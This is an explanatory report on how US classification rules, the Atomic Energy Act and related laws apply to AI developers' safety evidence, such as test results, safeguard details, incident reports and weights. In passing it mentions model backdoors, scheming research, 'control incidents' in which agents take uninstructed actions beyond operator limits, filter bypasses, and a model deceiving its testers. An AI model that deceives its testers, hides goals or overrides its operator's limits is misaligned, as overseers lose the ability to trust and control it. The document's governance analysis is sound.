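# Government Classification Rules and AI Developers' Confidential Safety Evidence

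## What safety evidence is, and what classification and clearances do

Classification places national security information under government secrecy rules. A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a particular person with such information, up to a stated level. Both exist to protect information the government itself holds. Safety evidence consists of the test results, safeguard designs, incident reports and internal-use records that would show whether an AI model is safe and whether its developer is keeping its safety commitments. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, this evidence mostly belongs to the companies that build them, which protect it as trade secrets. Governments have started to test these companies' models, sometimes in secret, which has raised the question of how far government secrecy rules can or should apply to the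 companies' files.

Suppose a reviewer with a Top Secret clearance, the highest of the three US levels, asks a developer for an internal report on a model it has not yet released. The report describes how far the model got when the company's staff tried to make it carry out a cyberattack. The developer refuses, and the clearance doesn't change that. It means the US government is willing to show the reviewer classified information, but no official has classified this report. The developer could ordinarily give the same report to someone without a clearance who had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

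### The evidence and who holds it

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a reviewer can need from a developer, model access and model information. Model access is what the reviewer can do with the model. With black-box access, the reviewer sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may also let the reviewer train the model further on chosen data. White-box access shows all the internal workings. Model information is what the developer reveals about the model: its training data, the settings and tools it runs with, the company's own test results, and the safeguards around it.

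Access to a model and information about it can't replace each other. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A reviewer who can only send prompts will struggle to find one, even with the full training dataset and the model's specification. But questioning a model won't reveal how many times the company tested it, which results the company left out, or whether staff were already relying on the model before the tests finished. Model information, which includes the cyberattack report, is often most of what a reviewer needs to check whether a developer kept its word.

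The table lists the main kinds of material such a reviewer would want. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, come under model access. Everything else in the table is model information.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Harm to the company if it leaks | Harm to national security if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | The developer; outside testers hold their own findings | Rivals learn what an unreleased model can do; bad results hurt the company's name | Transcripts may contain usable detail on pathogens or cyberattacks |
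| Safeguard details | The developer | Rivals copy its filters and safety training | Attackers learn how to get past the filters |
| Incident reports | The developer, and anyone it chose to notify | Customers and investors lose confidence | Readers learn of weaknesses nobody has fixed |
| Model weights | The developer, on its own or rented servers | The company loses the product itself | A hostile state or criminal group runs the model without safeguards |
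| Training methods | The developer | Rivals skip years of research | A hostile state builds a comparable model |
| Records of internal use | The developer | Rivals see unreleased models and research plans | Intruders learn which people and systems to target |

Developers can disclose test results in varying detail. Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal testing, minimal disclosure is a yes-or-no attestation. OpenAI gave one to METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI systems' ability to carry out substantial tasks on their own, assuring it that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but an outsider cannot check it. Comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose. An outsider could use these to notice, for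 example, that the developer had reported only results with the safeguards switched on, which made the model look less dangerous than it would once someone broke them. The same transcripts might describe a specific pathogen or a working way to bypass a filter.

Evidence about safeguards ranges from a list of protections, to the filters' trigger thresholds and error rates, to direct use of the filters and the hostile prompts used in safety training. Each step makes the evidence more useful to both reviewers and attackers.

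*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, gave incidents an official American definition. (The three agencies cover, respectively, technical standards, signals intelligence and the defence of civilian networks.) In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an outsider planted instructions that caused the agent's action, the agencies treat it as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. All ten practices in the guidance, including notifying the government, are voluntary, so a developer that follows none of them may be the only party that knows a near-miss took place.

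Model weights are the thing being examined more than a record of safety, and sharing them for review can lead to a leak. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the case as an example of accidental exposure. Anyone with enough computing power can run leaked weights and remove the safeguards.

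Records of internal use would show which employees and automated agents work with a model before release, on what tasks and under what monitoring. Charnock and colleagues put rules on employee access in the comprehensive grade, along with the most sensitive safeguard material.

### Harm to the company and harm to the country

Competitive harm falls on the company, such as when a rival copies a method, a customer leaves, or an investor decides that the developer's lead was smaller than it looked. Harm to national security falls on the public when a hostile state or criminal group gains a new capability or a way around a defence. Some items pose only one of these risks. A score showing that a new model trails a rival's at office work would hurt only the developer. A transcript with usable steps toward a pathogen would be dangerous if a hostile group obtained it, but it has little commercial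 value to another AI company, which probably has similar transcripts already.

Much safety evidence is sensitive both commercially and for national security. Hurel and colleagues ran workshops on the subject for a London defence institute, with Google's support, and consulted 39 experts in all. They name state-sponsored groups and competitors as the main threats, both for the theft of a model and for the theft of the know-how to rebuild one. Their example is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors indicted in 2025 over information about the hardware and software of the company's AI supercomputing centres. The charges were theft of trade secrets, which is a wrong against the owner, and economic espionage, which involves benefit to a foreign government.

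This overlap makes a refusal hard to interpret. A developer has both a sound security reason and a commercial reason to withhold the thresholds of its filters, and an outsider cannot tell which one decided the matter. Concern for reputation makes the motive even harder to identify. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage among the risks of letting evaluators study harmful capabilities, because worrying behaviour might become public. That damage is real for the company, but honest outside review will sometimes have to cause it, and embarrassment alone is not a national security reason to keep a bad result hidden.

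Test questions need secrecy to keep the test valid. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, published results from DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, which it developed with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale held the data back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, as its head of policy, Max Fenkell, explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). He said that models learn the test and their scores stop measuring the ability behind it. A leak could therefore ruin such a test even if no competitor or enemy had any use for the questions.

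### What makes information classified, and what makes it a trade secret

Classification policy aims to stop people and foreign nations from obtaining "government-held information" without authorisation and using it against the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, a 2010 briefing for Congress. Presidents have set most of the rules by executive order since 1940. Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the present system's levels and conditions.

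The three classification levels differ by how much damage to national security an official could reasonably expect from a leak. Confidential means damage, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. At each level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who doubts only the level must choose the lower one.

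The order reserves the decision to classify information for the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and government officials with a written delegation. Each is an "original classification authority", someone who can decide for the first time that information is classified. People who later copy or summarise the material do not need that power, but they must carry over its markings. A company executive cannot classify a test report by stamping it Secret. Even an authorised official may classify information only if, among other conditions, it belongs to the US government, comes from work done by or for it, or is under its control, so it is not enough for the information to seem dangerous.

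A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. An agency head or their designee must have found the person eligible, which is what people ordinarily mean by a clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. They must also need the particular information for their work, a condition called need to know. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to everything marked Top Secret. For example, an engineer whom the Navy cleared to work on submarine reactors is not entitled to read an intelligence agency's tests of an AI model, even if the tests are classified at the same level as the reactor files.

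Trade secrets differ from classified information in almost every respect. Under US federal law, business information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner does not need official approval or have to mark the material. The owner decides who may see it, and can show it to outsiders without losing protection as long as they promise confidentiality. A trade secret loses its protection once it is generally published, but under the White House order a leak does not by itself declassify anything, so cleared staff may still have to treat a document as classified after a newspaper has published it.

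### Who the reviewers are

Some reviewers work for governments. In the United States, the government's principal tester and the industry's main point of contact is a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which has confused some of them, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By October the centre had been renamed again, as shown by the title of its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads what NIST calls "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may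 threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Much of its work therefore involves material that no clearance governs.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process under the National Security Agency (NSA) for measuring how good models are at cyber operations. The agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check.

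Britain's counterpart to the American centre is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. There is also a small group of independent organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Hurel and colleagues also list Irregular, which focuses on cybersecurity, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing for safety and security.

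Government testers do not always get more time with a model than private ones. When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Apollo and the British institute each had less than a week with it, as Charnock and colleagues note. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they meet their duties under European law, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. One release is little evidence of how often government and private testers get similar access.

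A Top Secret clearance would help the reviewer who asked for the cyberattack report only if the report were classified, and the reviewer would still have to show a need to know. Could a US official lawfully classify a document that a private company wrote about its own product? If so, would classifying it make the public safer, or only less informed? If the report stays unclassified, what does anyone gain by giving its readers clearances?

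## When company information can be classified under the US executive order

Section 1.1 of Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions that an official must meet to classify information. The developer's cyberattack report would probably meet the condition on subject matter, and might well meet the one on harm from release. It would most likely fail the ownership condition, which covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it.

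The order still appears to be in force. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions*, part of the regulation agencies follow in carrying out the order, was current to 12 August 2026 and still uses the order's 2009 section numbers. The Defense Department's classification manual, last revised in January 2025, also cites the order as its authority. This evidence is indirect, because a regulation can lag behind an amendment, but neither text contains any sign that the four conditions have changed.

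### The four conditions

Only an official with original classification authority can decide to classify new information. Agencies must keep the number of these officials to the minimum they need, appoint each one in writing, and train them every year. An official who misses the training loses the authority until they complete it, unless they get a waiver. The Department of Defense manual *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) lists original classification among the tasks that contractors may not perform. A private testing firm working for a defence agency therefore cannot classify a new finding itself.

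The next test is ownership, which information passes if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced, or controls it. The government might own information because it bought the rights to it. Government staff produce information when they write up their own tests, and a contractor produces it for the government when it writes a commissioned report. A company that tests its own product, at its own expense and for its own use, fits none of these cases. Most safety evidence therefore passes only if it is under the government's "control", a term the order does not define.

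The information must also fall into one of the eight subject categories in section 1.4. Half of them have little to do with AI companies: military plans and weapons, foreign government information, foreign relations, and government programmes for safeguarding nuclear material. Safety evidence could fall under any of the others:

- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, which might include a training method
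- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security, which might include the cyberattack report
- the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, which might include a biological-risk result
- intelligence activities, sources and methods, together with cryptology, the making and breaking of codes

Finally, the official must be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The order counts only harm to national defence or foreign relations that would result from the disclosure itself. The danger a model poses is therefore separate from the damage that publishing a document about it could do. If a developer's report shows that its model has given thousands of patients bad medical advice, publishing the report would not hurt national defence and would probably help the patients.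 A short note on how to get past a model's filter for questions about nerve agents may describe no harm that has happened yet, but publishing it could do a good deal of harm.

An official who classifies information must also set a date or event that will end the classification. If the official can't set an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. The order allows longer periods only for a few subjects, such as the identities of secret human sources. Trade secret protection has no fixed limit and lasts as long as the owner can keep the information secret.

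The ownership test also appears in the order's definition of "information", which covers knowledge and documentary material in any physical form if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. A file of model weights could be in a form the definition covers, but if it fails the ownership test, it is not "information" under the order, and the order's other rules do not apply to it either.

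### Purposes that rule out classification

Even information that meets all four conditions is off limits if the official has the wrong reason for classifying it. Section 1.7 bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency
- restrain competition
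- prevent or delay the release of information that national security does not require them to protect

The ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment covers companies, because it names organisations as well as agencies. A developer could not properly ask an official to classify a bad test result to avoid embarrassment before a share sale. An official also could not properly classify one company's training method to keep it from a rival.

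These bans concern the official's purpose, so a valid decision can still happen to hide something embarrassing. For example, an incident report might show that a developer broke a safety commitment and also exactly how an intruder could repeat the attack. If the report passes the ownership test, an official could classify the attack details for a good reason. The order requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified, so the account of the broken commitment should stay unclassified, though in practice this depends on how carefully the official separates the two.

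A company would find it hard to contest a bad classification decision. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. It encourages "authorized holders", meaning people who already meet the conditions for access, to challenge classifications they think improper, and they can appeal to an interagency panel. An uncleared executive would not qualify, even if their company wrote the document. Officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently misclassify information risk sanctions ranging from a reprimand to removal.

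Section 1.7 also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. However, an agency can classify a document it has never properly released, even after a journalist requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. The document must meet the usual conditions for classification, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official must take part in or direct the decision. A developer that gives an agency an unclassified incident report therefore cannot be sure that the agency's copy will stay unclassified.

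### How the ownership test developed

A new classification order often repeals the previous one, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a protection lasts only as long as each president keeps it. An explicit rule for private research, for example, did not last.

The rule appeared in paragraph 1-603 of Carter's *Executive Order 12065* (1978). It barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research "until and unless the government acquires a proprietary interest" in it. The rule had an exception for work that incorporated or revealed classified information the developer had earlier been given access to. Carter's order also contained the ownership phrase, but only in the definition of classified information.

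Paragraph 1-603 also left the patent secrecy law unchanged. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) pointed out that the government could apparently still restrict patent applications from "John Does", the military patent board's name for inventors outside the defence world, even though it had no stake in their inventions.

President Reagan's Executive Order 12356 of 1982, reprinted in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), dropped the rule in paragraph 1-603. It kept the ownership phrase, but in the definition of "information", and the bans on classifying information to restrain competition and on classifying basic research unrelated to national security. It favoured secrecy more in other respects. It added cryptology to the subject categories and required people with reasonable doubt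 about whether information should be classified to protect it as if it were until an official decided, within 30 days.

President Clinton's Executive Order 12958, issued in 1995, made the ownership test one of four express conditions for classification and defined "control". It also ended senior officials' power to add to the list of subject categories and directed officials to leave information unclassified when in significant doubt. Obama's 2009 order kept the ownership test as an express condition but omitted the definition of control, which now appears in the implementing regulation. Neither order restored Carter's rule on private research.

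The reason Reagan's order dropped Carter's rule affects how to read the present test. Reagan's drafters may have wanted the freedom to classify some private research, or they may have thought the rule unnecessary because research that the government neither owned nor controlled would fail the ownership test anyway. The orders themselves support either explanation.

The Defense Department kept a version of Carter's rule for its own staff. It appears in the Department of Defense's *DoD 5200.1-R* (1997), a regulation issued under Clinton's order, and again in the current manual. Both cover "independent research and development", which an older Department of Defense instruction defines as work that no grant sponsors and no contract requires. If a company did such work without access to related classified information, the department may not classify the result except in two cases:

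- the government first acquires a proprietary interest in the information
- the company asks the department to bring it under the classification system, and keeps ownership

Under the manual, a company's information cannot be classified if the company refuses to go through the clearance process and the government acquires no proprietary interest in the information. Officials can then consider other controls, such as export rules.

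The department had defence contractors in mind. *New DOD Rule Supports Independent Research, Development* (Pellerin, 2012) describes independent research as a contractor's own investment, which the department will reimburse, at a cost of about $4 billion a year. An AI developer with no defence contract is less clearly covered, since the manual's wording is research by a "contractor or individual". It would be odd, though, for a company to have less protection because it had taken no defence money.

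The manual applies to the NSA, a defence agency that runs the classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It does not alter the separate powers that heads of intelligence agencies hold under the Director of National Intelligence's policies. It also does not bind civilian agencies such as NIST, which houses the government's main AI testing centre, so an official there would have only the order and its regulation as guidance.

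### Does holding a copy give the government control?

Suppose the developer does send its cyberattack report to a government tester. The company still owns the report and wrote it for its own purposes, so an official could classify the tester's copy only if the tester's possession of it puts the information "under the control" of the government.

The first argument for yes is the order's wording, which lists control as an alternative to ownership and production. Control must therefore cover at least some information that the government neither owns nor produced. A document from outside the government is an obvious candidate. The agency that receives it controls it in the everyday sense, since it can lock the document away and decide which of its own staff may read it.

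The best support for this reading is that the order lets agencies classify information that another government provides in confidence. The United States did not write that information and usually doesn't own it, but it must still pass the ownership test, so control must be able to extend to material that originated elsewhere. The order also mentions confidential sources, including private organisations, that give the government information on national security matters and expect confidentiality. If an agency can classify what such a source reports, there seems to be no reason why it could never classify a developer's report.

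The argument that the government does not control the report rests on the Code of Federal Regulations, which defines control as the authority of "the agency that originates information", or its successor, to regulate access to that information. The developer, not an agency, originated the report. The definition also concerns access to the information itself, which is broader than access to one copy. After sending the report, the developer can still show it to its investors, a rival or a newspaper, and the tester has no evident power to prevent that.

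The regulation's same list of definitions uses other words for merely having a document, with "possession" for records that pass to a new agency and "received" for documents that come in from outside. For records that contractors hold, Obama's order refers to the agency's control "under the terms of the contract". This suggests that control means a legal power to decide who sees the material, which an agency doesn't get simply by having the file on its server.

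Treating every copy the government receives as under its control would also mean that the ownership test excluded almost nothing. An official normally has to see a document before judging what damage it could cause, so almost any company document that an official was in a position to classify would already have passed. The Defense Department's rule also supports requiring more than receipt, because it does not let possession alone qualify a document. But the rule could also be evidence for the opposite view, since the department might have written an explicit protection because it feared that the order itself gave none.

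The CIA defines control differently in its rules for handling records requests. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, the term means ownership, or the agency's authority under "Federal statute or privilege" to regulate official or public access to records. This definition doesn't require the agency to have originated the information, which supports the broad reading. But the authority must still have a legal source, and possessing the information isn't enough to establish it.

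On balance, the narrow reading fits the text better, but it can't be the whole answer because, applied strictly, it would also exclude foreign government information. A sensible way to resolve this is to look at the terms on which the information was shared. Foreign governments share secrets on the understanding that the United States will guard them and decide which Americans may see them. If a developer agreed to similar terms when lending a model or sending a report, an official would have a fair claim to control. That claim is weak if the agreement lets the company decide who gets access. The agreement may therefore matter more than whether the agency received a copy or only looked at the company's screen.

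The order's sanctions apply to government employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. Even if an official successfully claimed that the government controlled the information, a developer outside those groups could apparently publish its own original without breaching the order, although other laws might stop it. The order lets an agency head ask the Attorney General to interpret a disputed provision, and that may be the most likely way for the government to settle what "control" means.

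### Company staff who produce sensitive results, and compilations

Section 1.3(e) applies to employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees of an agency who have no classification authority but come across information that seems to need classification. They must protect the information as the order requires and promptly send it to an agency with an interest in the subject and the authority to classify it. That agency has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

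This duty applies to a company whose staff find a new cyberattack technique while working on an agency contract. If the company has no tie to an agency, the section does not require it to report a similar finding from its own laboratory. A voluntary testing agreement does not clearly make a developer a contractor, since being tested is different from doing work for the government. The duty has expanded over time to cover more groups. Carter's version covered only employees and contractors, Reagan's added licensees and grantees, and Clinton's added certificate holders.

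Submitting a result to an agency does not make it classified. The agency must still apply the four conditions, and the Defense Department's manual tells its officials to respect the rule on independent research when a company submits information. Section 1.3(e) is better understood as a way to get a classification decision from someone qualified than as a power over private findings.

Under the compilation rule, an official may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards and that no item reveals alone. For example, an agency analyst might make a table combining public test scores for five models, the developers' published notes on their filters, and a list of which models power companies use. Each item is fairly harmless alone, but the table might show that the model with the weakest protection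 against cyberattack requests runs in a particular part of the electricity grid. The analyst produced the table for the government, so it would pass the ownership test, and an official could probably classify it.

The developers' scores and notes would remain unclassified, because the rule covers only what the combination adds. An official also couldn't use the rule to classify a summary that a developer compiled from its own files. The summary may reveal a sensitive pattern, but like any other document, it has to meet the ownership test before it can be classified.

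### Six items put through the test

The table shows how the four conditions apply to six kinds of safety evidence. It covers cases where the developer has no agreement with the government beyond what the first column describes, and where its staff did not draw on classified information.

| Item | Authorised official | Ownership test | Subject category | Damage from disclosure | Can an official classify it? |
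|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of model weights lent to an agency for testing | One at the agency could decide | Uncertain; depends on control | Probably, as technology relating to national security | Likely for a leading model, which a hostile state could run | Only if the loan gives the agency control |
| Company's own biological-risk result, kept in-house | Nobody at the company can decide | Fails | Yes, if it bears on weapons | Likely for usable steps, doubtful for a bare score | No |
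| Incident report sent voluntarily to an agency | One at the agency could decide | Uncertain; depends on control | Possibly, as a weakness in a system relating to national security | Possible until someone fixes the weakness | Only if the terms of sending it give the agency control |
| Safeguard thresholds, kept in-house | Nobody at the company can decide | Fails | Possibly, as a system's vulnerabilities | Possible, if attackers could use them to avoid the filters | No |
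| Training method developed with company money | Nobody at the company can decide | Fails | Possibly, unless it is basic research with no clear link to national security | Possible, if it would help a hostile state | No, unless the government acquires an interest or control |
| Report written for an agency under contract | One at the agency could decide | Passes, as work produced for the government | Depends on the subject | Depends on the content | Yes, for the parts that meet the last two conditions |

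The biological-risk result may well be the most dangerous document in the table, but an official cannot classify it while it stays with the company. A dull contract report, by contrast, could be partly Secret. If the agency had paid the company to run the same biological test, the report would pass the ownership test and an official could classify the usable steps, even though the science and the danger would be the same.

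The safeguard thresholds clearly fail the test now, but sharing them with an agency would make their status uncertain, like that of the incident report. A developer that wants to keep control of its evidence therefore has some reason to show it to officials on its own premises, or to share it only under written terms. A developer that wants the government to guard its evidence can instead offer terms that give the government control, and the Defense Department's manual lets it do so without giving up ownership.

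### The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced

In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to a December 2026 report in The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

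The findings meet the subject condition because cryptology is a listed category. An official could probably also describe the damage, since a working method might help a foreign intelligence service read protected messages. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but the condition concerns what disclosing the methods could lead to.

Ownership is harder to settle. The companies discovered the weaknesses while testing their own models, which is not work for the government unless an agency commissioned it. Sharing the findings with the government did not transfer ownership, but it may have given the government control, depending on the terms. A defence agency such as the NSA, if it applied the rule on independent research, would need a proprietary interest in the findings or a request from the companies to classify them, unless the companies' staff had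 used related classified information. Officials could classify the government's own analysis of the weaknesses if it met the other conditions, because government staff produced it.

An official may have classified some of this material or none of it. The companies' silence about their methods is no evidence either way, since a company can keep its own discovery secret even if it isn't classified.

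### British and EU rules

Britain has no ownership test like the American one. The Cabinet Office's Government Security Classifications policy applies to information that the government collects, stores, processes, generates or shares in its work, including information it receives from outside partners. A developer's report would therefore come under the policy once the AI Security Institute received it, with no need to show that the government controls it. Most government information carries the lowest marking, Official, while more sensitive material is marked Secret or Top Secret. The marking governs how the institute handles its copy but does not by itself turn the developer's own files into government secrets.

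The EU's definition also leaves ownership out. Under the European Commission's 2015 security rules, EU classified information is any information or material that carries an EU classification and whose unauthorised disclosure could harm the interests of the Union or its member states. Its "originator" is the body under whose authority it was created or introduced into the Union's structures. A company document that the Commission's AI Office took in and classified could fit that description, even though the company wrote it. The American definition of control mentions only the agency that originates the information, so whether the same document could be classified under the US order is a harder question.

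## Laws that restrict private information whoever owns it

The ownership test limits officials who classify information under the executive order, but not Congress, which has passed laws restricting nuclear information, patent applications and exports even when a private company created and still owns the material. The nuclear and patent laws cover very little of an AI developer's safety evidence. Export control could cover much more, but the government first used it to cut off access to AI models only in June 2026, and no court has ruled on whether that was lawful.

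### Nuclear information that is secret from its creation

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the 1954 act that replaced that law. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

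Under the executive order, information stays unclassified until an official classifies it. But information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified from the moment someone creates it, which specialists call "born classified". Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the government doesn't have to own or control the information either. A private researcher may produce Restricted Data but may not pass it to anyone who isn't authorised to receive it. A researcher without a clearance could lose the right to keep their own results.

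The law is this broad partly because Congress could not find a narrower rule that worked. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, from December 1945, would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found it too hard to separate the two. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 also made them more cautious, and the final Act controlled nearly all information of both kinds.

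Someone has to judge whether new information fits the definition. Under a regulation the Department of Energy issued in 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make this judgement about privately generated information, and they must do so personally and in writing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of information born classified. In theory the information was secret before the Secretary saw it, but the regulation reads as though the Secretary's decision makes it secret. A company waiting for that decision would be unwise to show the material to anyone.

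### The Progressive case

For decades the government enforced the Act against private parties mostly by asking them to comply. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies already printed.

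*The Progressive*, a political magazine, refused a similar request in 1979. Its writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees and put together an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger lay in Morland's combination of concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. Judge Robert Warren, of the federal trial court in Wisconsin, granted a preliminary injunction with some apprehension.

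The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe someone will use the data to injure it. It also lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against anyone about to break the law. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren did not look closely at what the magazine's staff believed. Once he found the article could do harm, he treated the publisher as having reason to believe it would.

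The injunction ended after another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing essentially the same information and the government dropped its lawsuit. No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional. According to Quist, this is the only case in which the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that would not comply. The main authority on private nuclear secrets is therefore one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which does not bind other courts.

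### Private technology that the government has classified

The government has also applied the Act to inventions. On 26 June 2001 the Secretary of Energy determined that some privately generated information about SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, was Restricted Data. This was the first such determination under the 1998 regulation.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group that tracks government secrecy, first reported that this was the only time the government had classified privately generated information under the Act, but later published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the director of the Department of Energy's classification office, remembered at least one more case, involving a technology like AVLIS, another way of separating isotopes with lasers. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the office, recalled that the government had also treated some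 of the laser fusion technology of KMS Fusion, a private company, as classified in the early 1970s. Both men were speaking from memory, so there may well be other cases.

Officials have also sought out private work to review. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice instructing anyone working on isotope separation to tell the Commission once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could give them guidance on classification. A few years earlier, the Commission had asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, and they did, although it had granted them permits for access to the classified data.

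In its correction, the Federation distinguished these cases from Morland's. He had pieced together something that government scientists already knew and had classified, while SILEX was new. An AI model might reconstruct an old weapons secret from public sources, as Morland did, or help a company devise an enrichment process that no government has seen. In the second case, officials would have no existing secret to compare the process with, and might not learn of it unless the company told them.

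### What the Act could reach at an AI company

Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University argue that the Act may already apply to AI models. If a model generates instructions for building a nuclear bomb, it may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public material. They think the chance of liability is high. The Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction before a release.

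They extend the argument to model weights. If the weights hold nuclear secrets that anyone can retrieve by asking questions, the weights, or the relevant part of them, may have become Restricted Data when training put the information there. This matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download, because users can easily remove their filters. A developer that keeps its weights private can filter the answers, and in that case perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

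Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's own warnings could be used against it as evidence of intent. A company that has said publicly that its models may soon pose nuclear risks would struggle to deny that it had reason to expect harm. If courts accepted this argument, developers would have a reason to say less about the dangers of their models, which would be bad for safety.

The argument is stronger for outputs than for weights. An answer with working design details is much like Morland's article, but the weights are billions of numbers from which a human reader can learn nothing about bombs, and no court has considered whether such a file can be data "concerning" weapons. Even for outputs, the argument needs limits, because the government has declassified a great deal of nuclear information and a model that repeats it communicates no Restricted Data. Cases where the model adds something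 to that information would be difficult. Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 from public sources and whose work, by their account, the government then classified.

The Atomic Energy Act most clearly applies to transcripts of tests of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. If a developer's staff ask a model to design a weapon component and it gives accurate details that the government has never declassified, the transcript would be Restricted Data, even if the company ran the test on its own computers and at its own expense. A transcript about a pathogen would not be, because the Act does not cover biology. Test questions that government weapons specialists write, as they have for tests of Anthropic's Claude, could also contain Restricted Data. So could a detailed list of the subjects that a nuclear filter blocks.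 A score alone probably would not, because it describes the model's ability without revealing how a weapon works.

Most other safety evidence falls outside the Act, so it can't be born classified, no matter how alarming it is. The cyberattack report that the developer refused to hand over has nothing to do with nuclear weapons or nuclear energy. The same is true of a log of a model deceiving its testers, or a record showing that staff relied on a model before the tests were finished.

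In 1980 Congress amended the Act to protect private security details without classifying them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted in the late 1970s to keep power companies' plans for guarding reactors and fuel secret. But Carter's order, then in force, let it classify only government programmes for safeguarding nuclear material, and these plans belonged to the companies. The amendment created a category called Safeguards Information, under which the Commission can prohibit disclosures that could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm by making theft or sabotage more likely. An AI developer's filter thresholds are comparable, since the company owns them and an attacker could use them, but the law covers only nuclear materials and facilities.

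### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to any technology, provided that someone has applied for a patent on it. The government can impose secrecy even if a private company owns the application entirely and developed the invention without public money, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The Patent Office's summary in the Federal Register (2025) and a longer guide, Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, describe the procedure:

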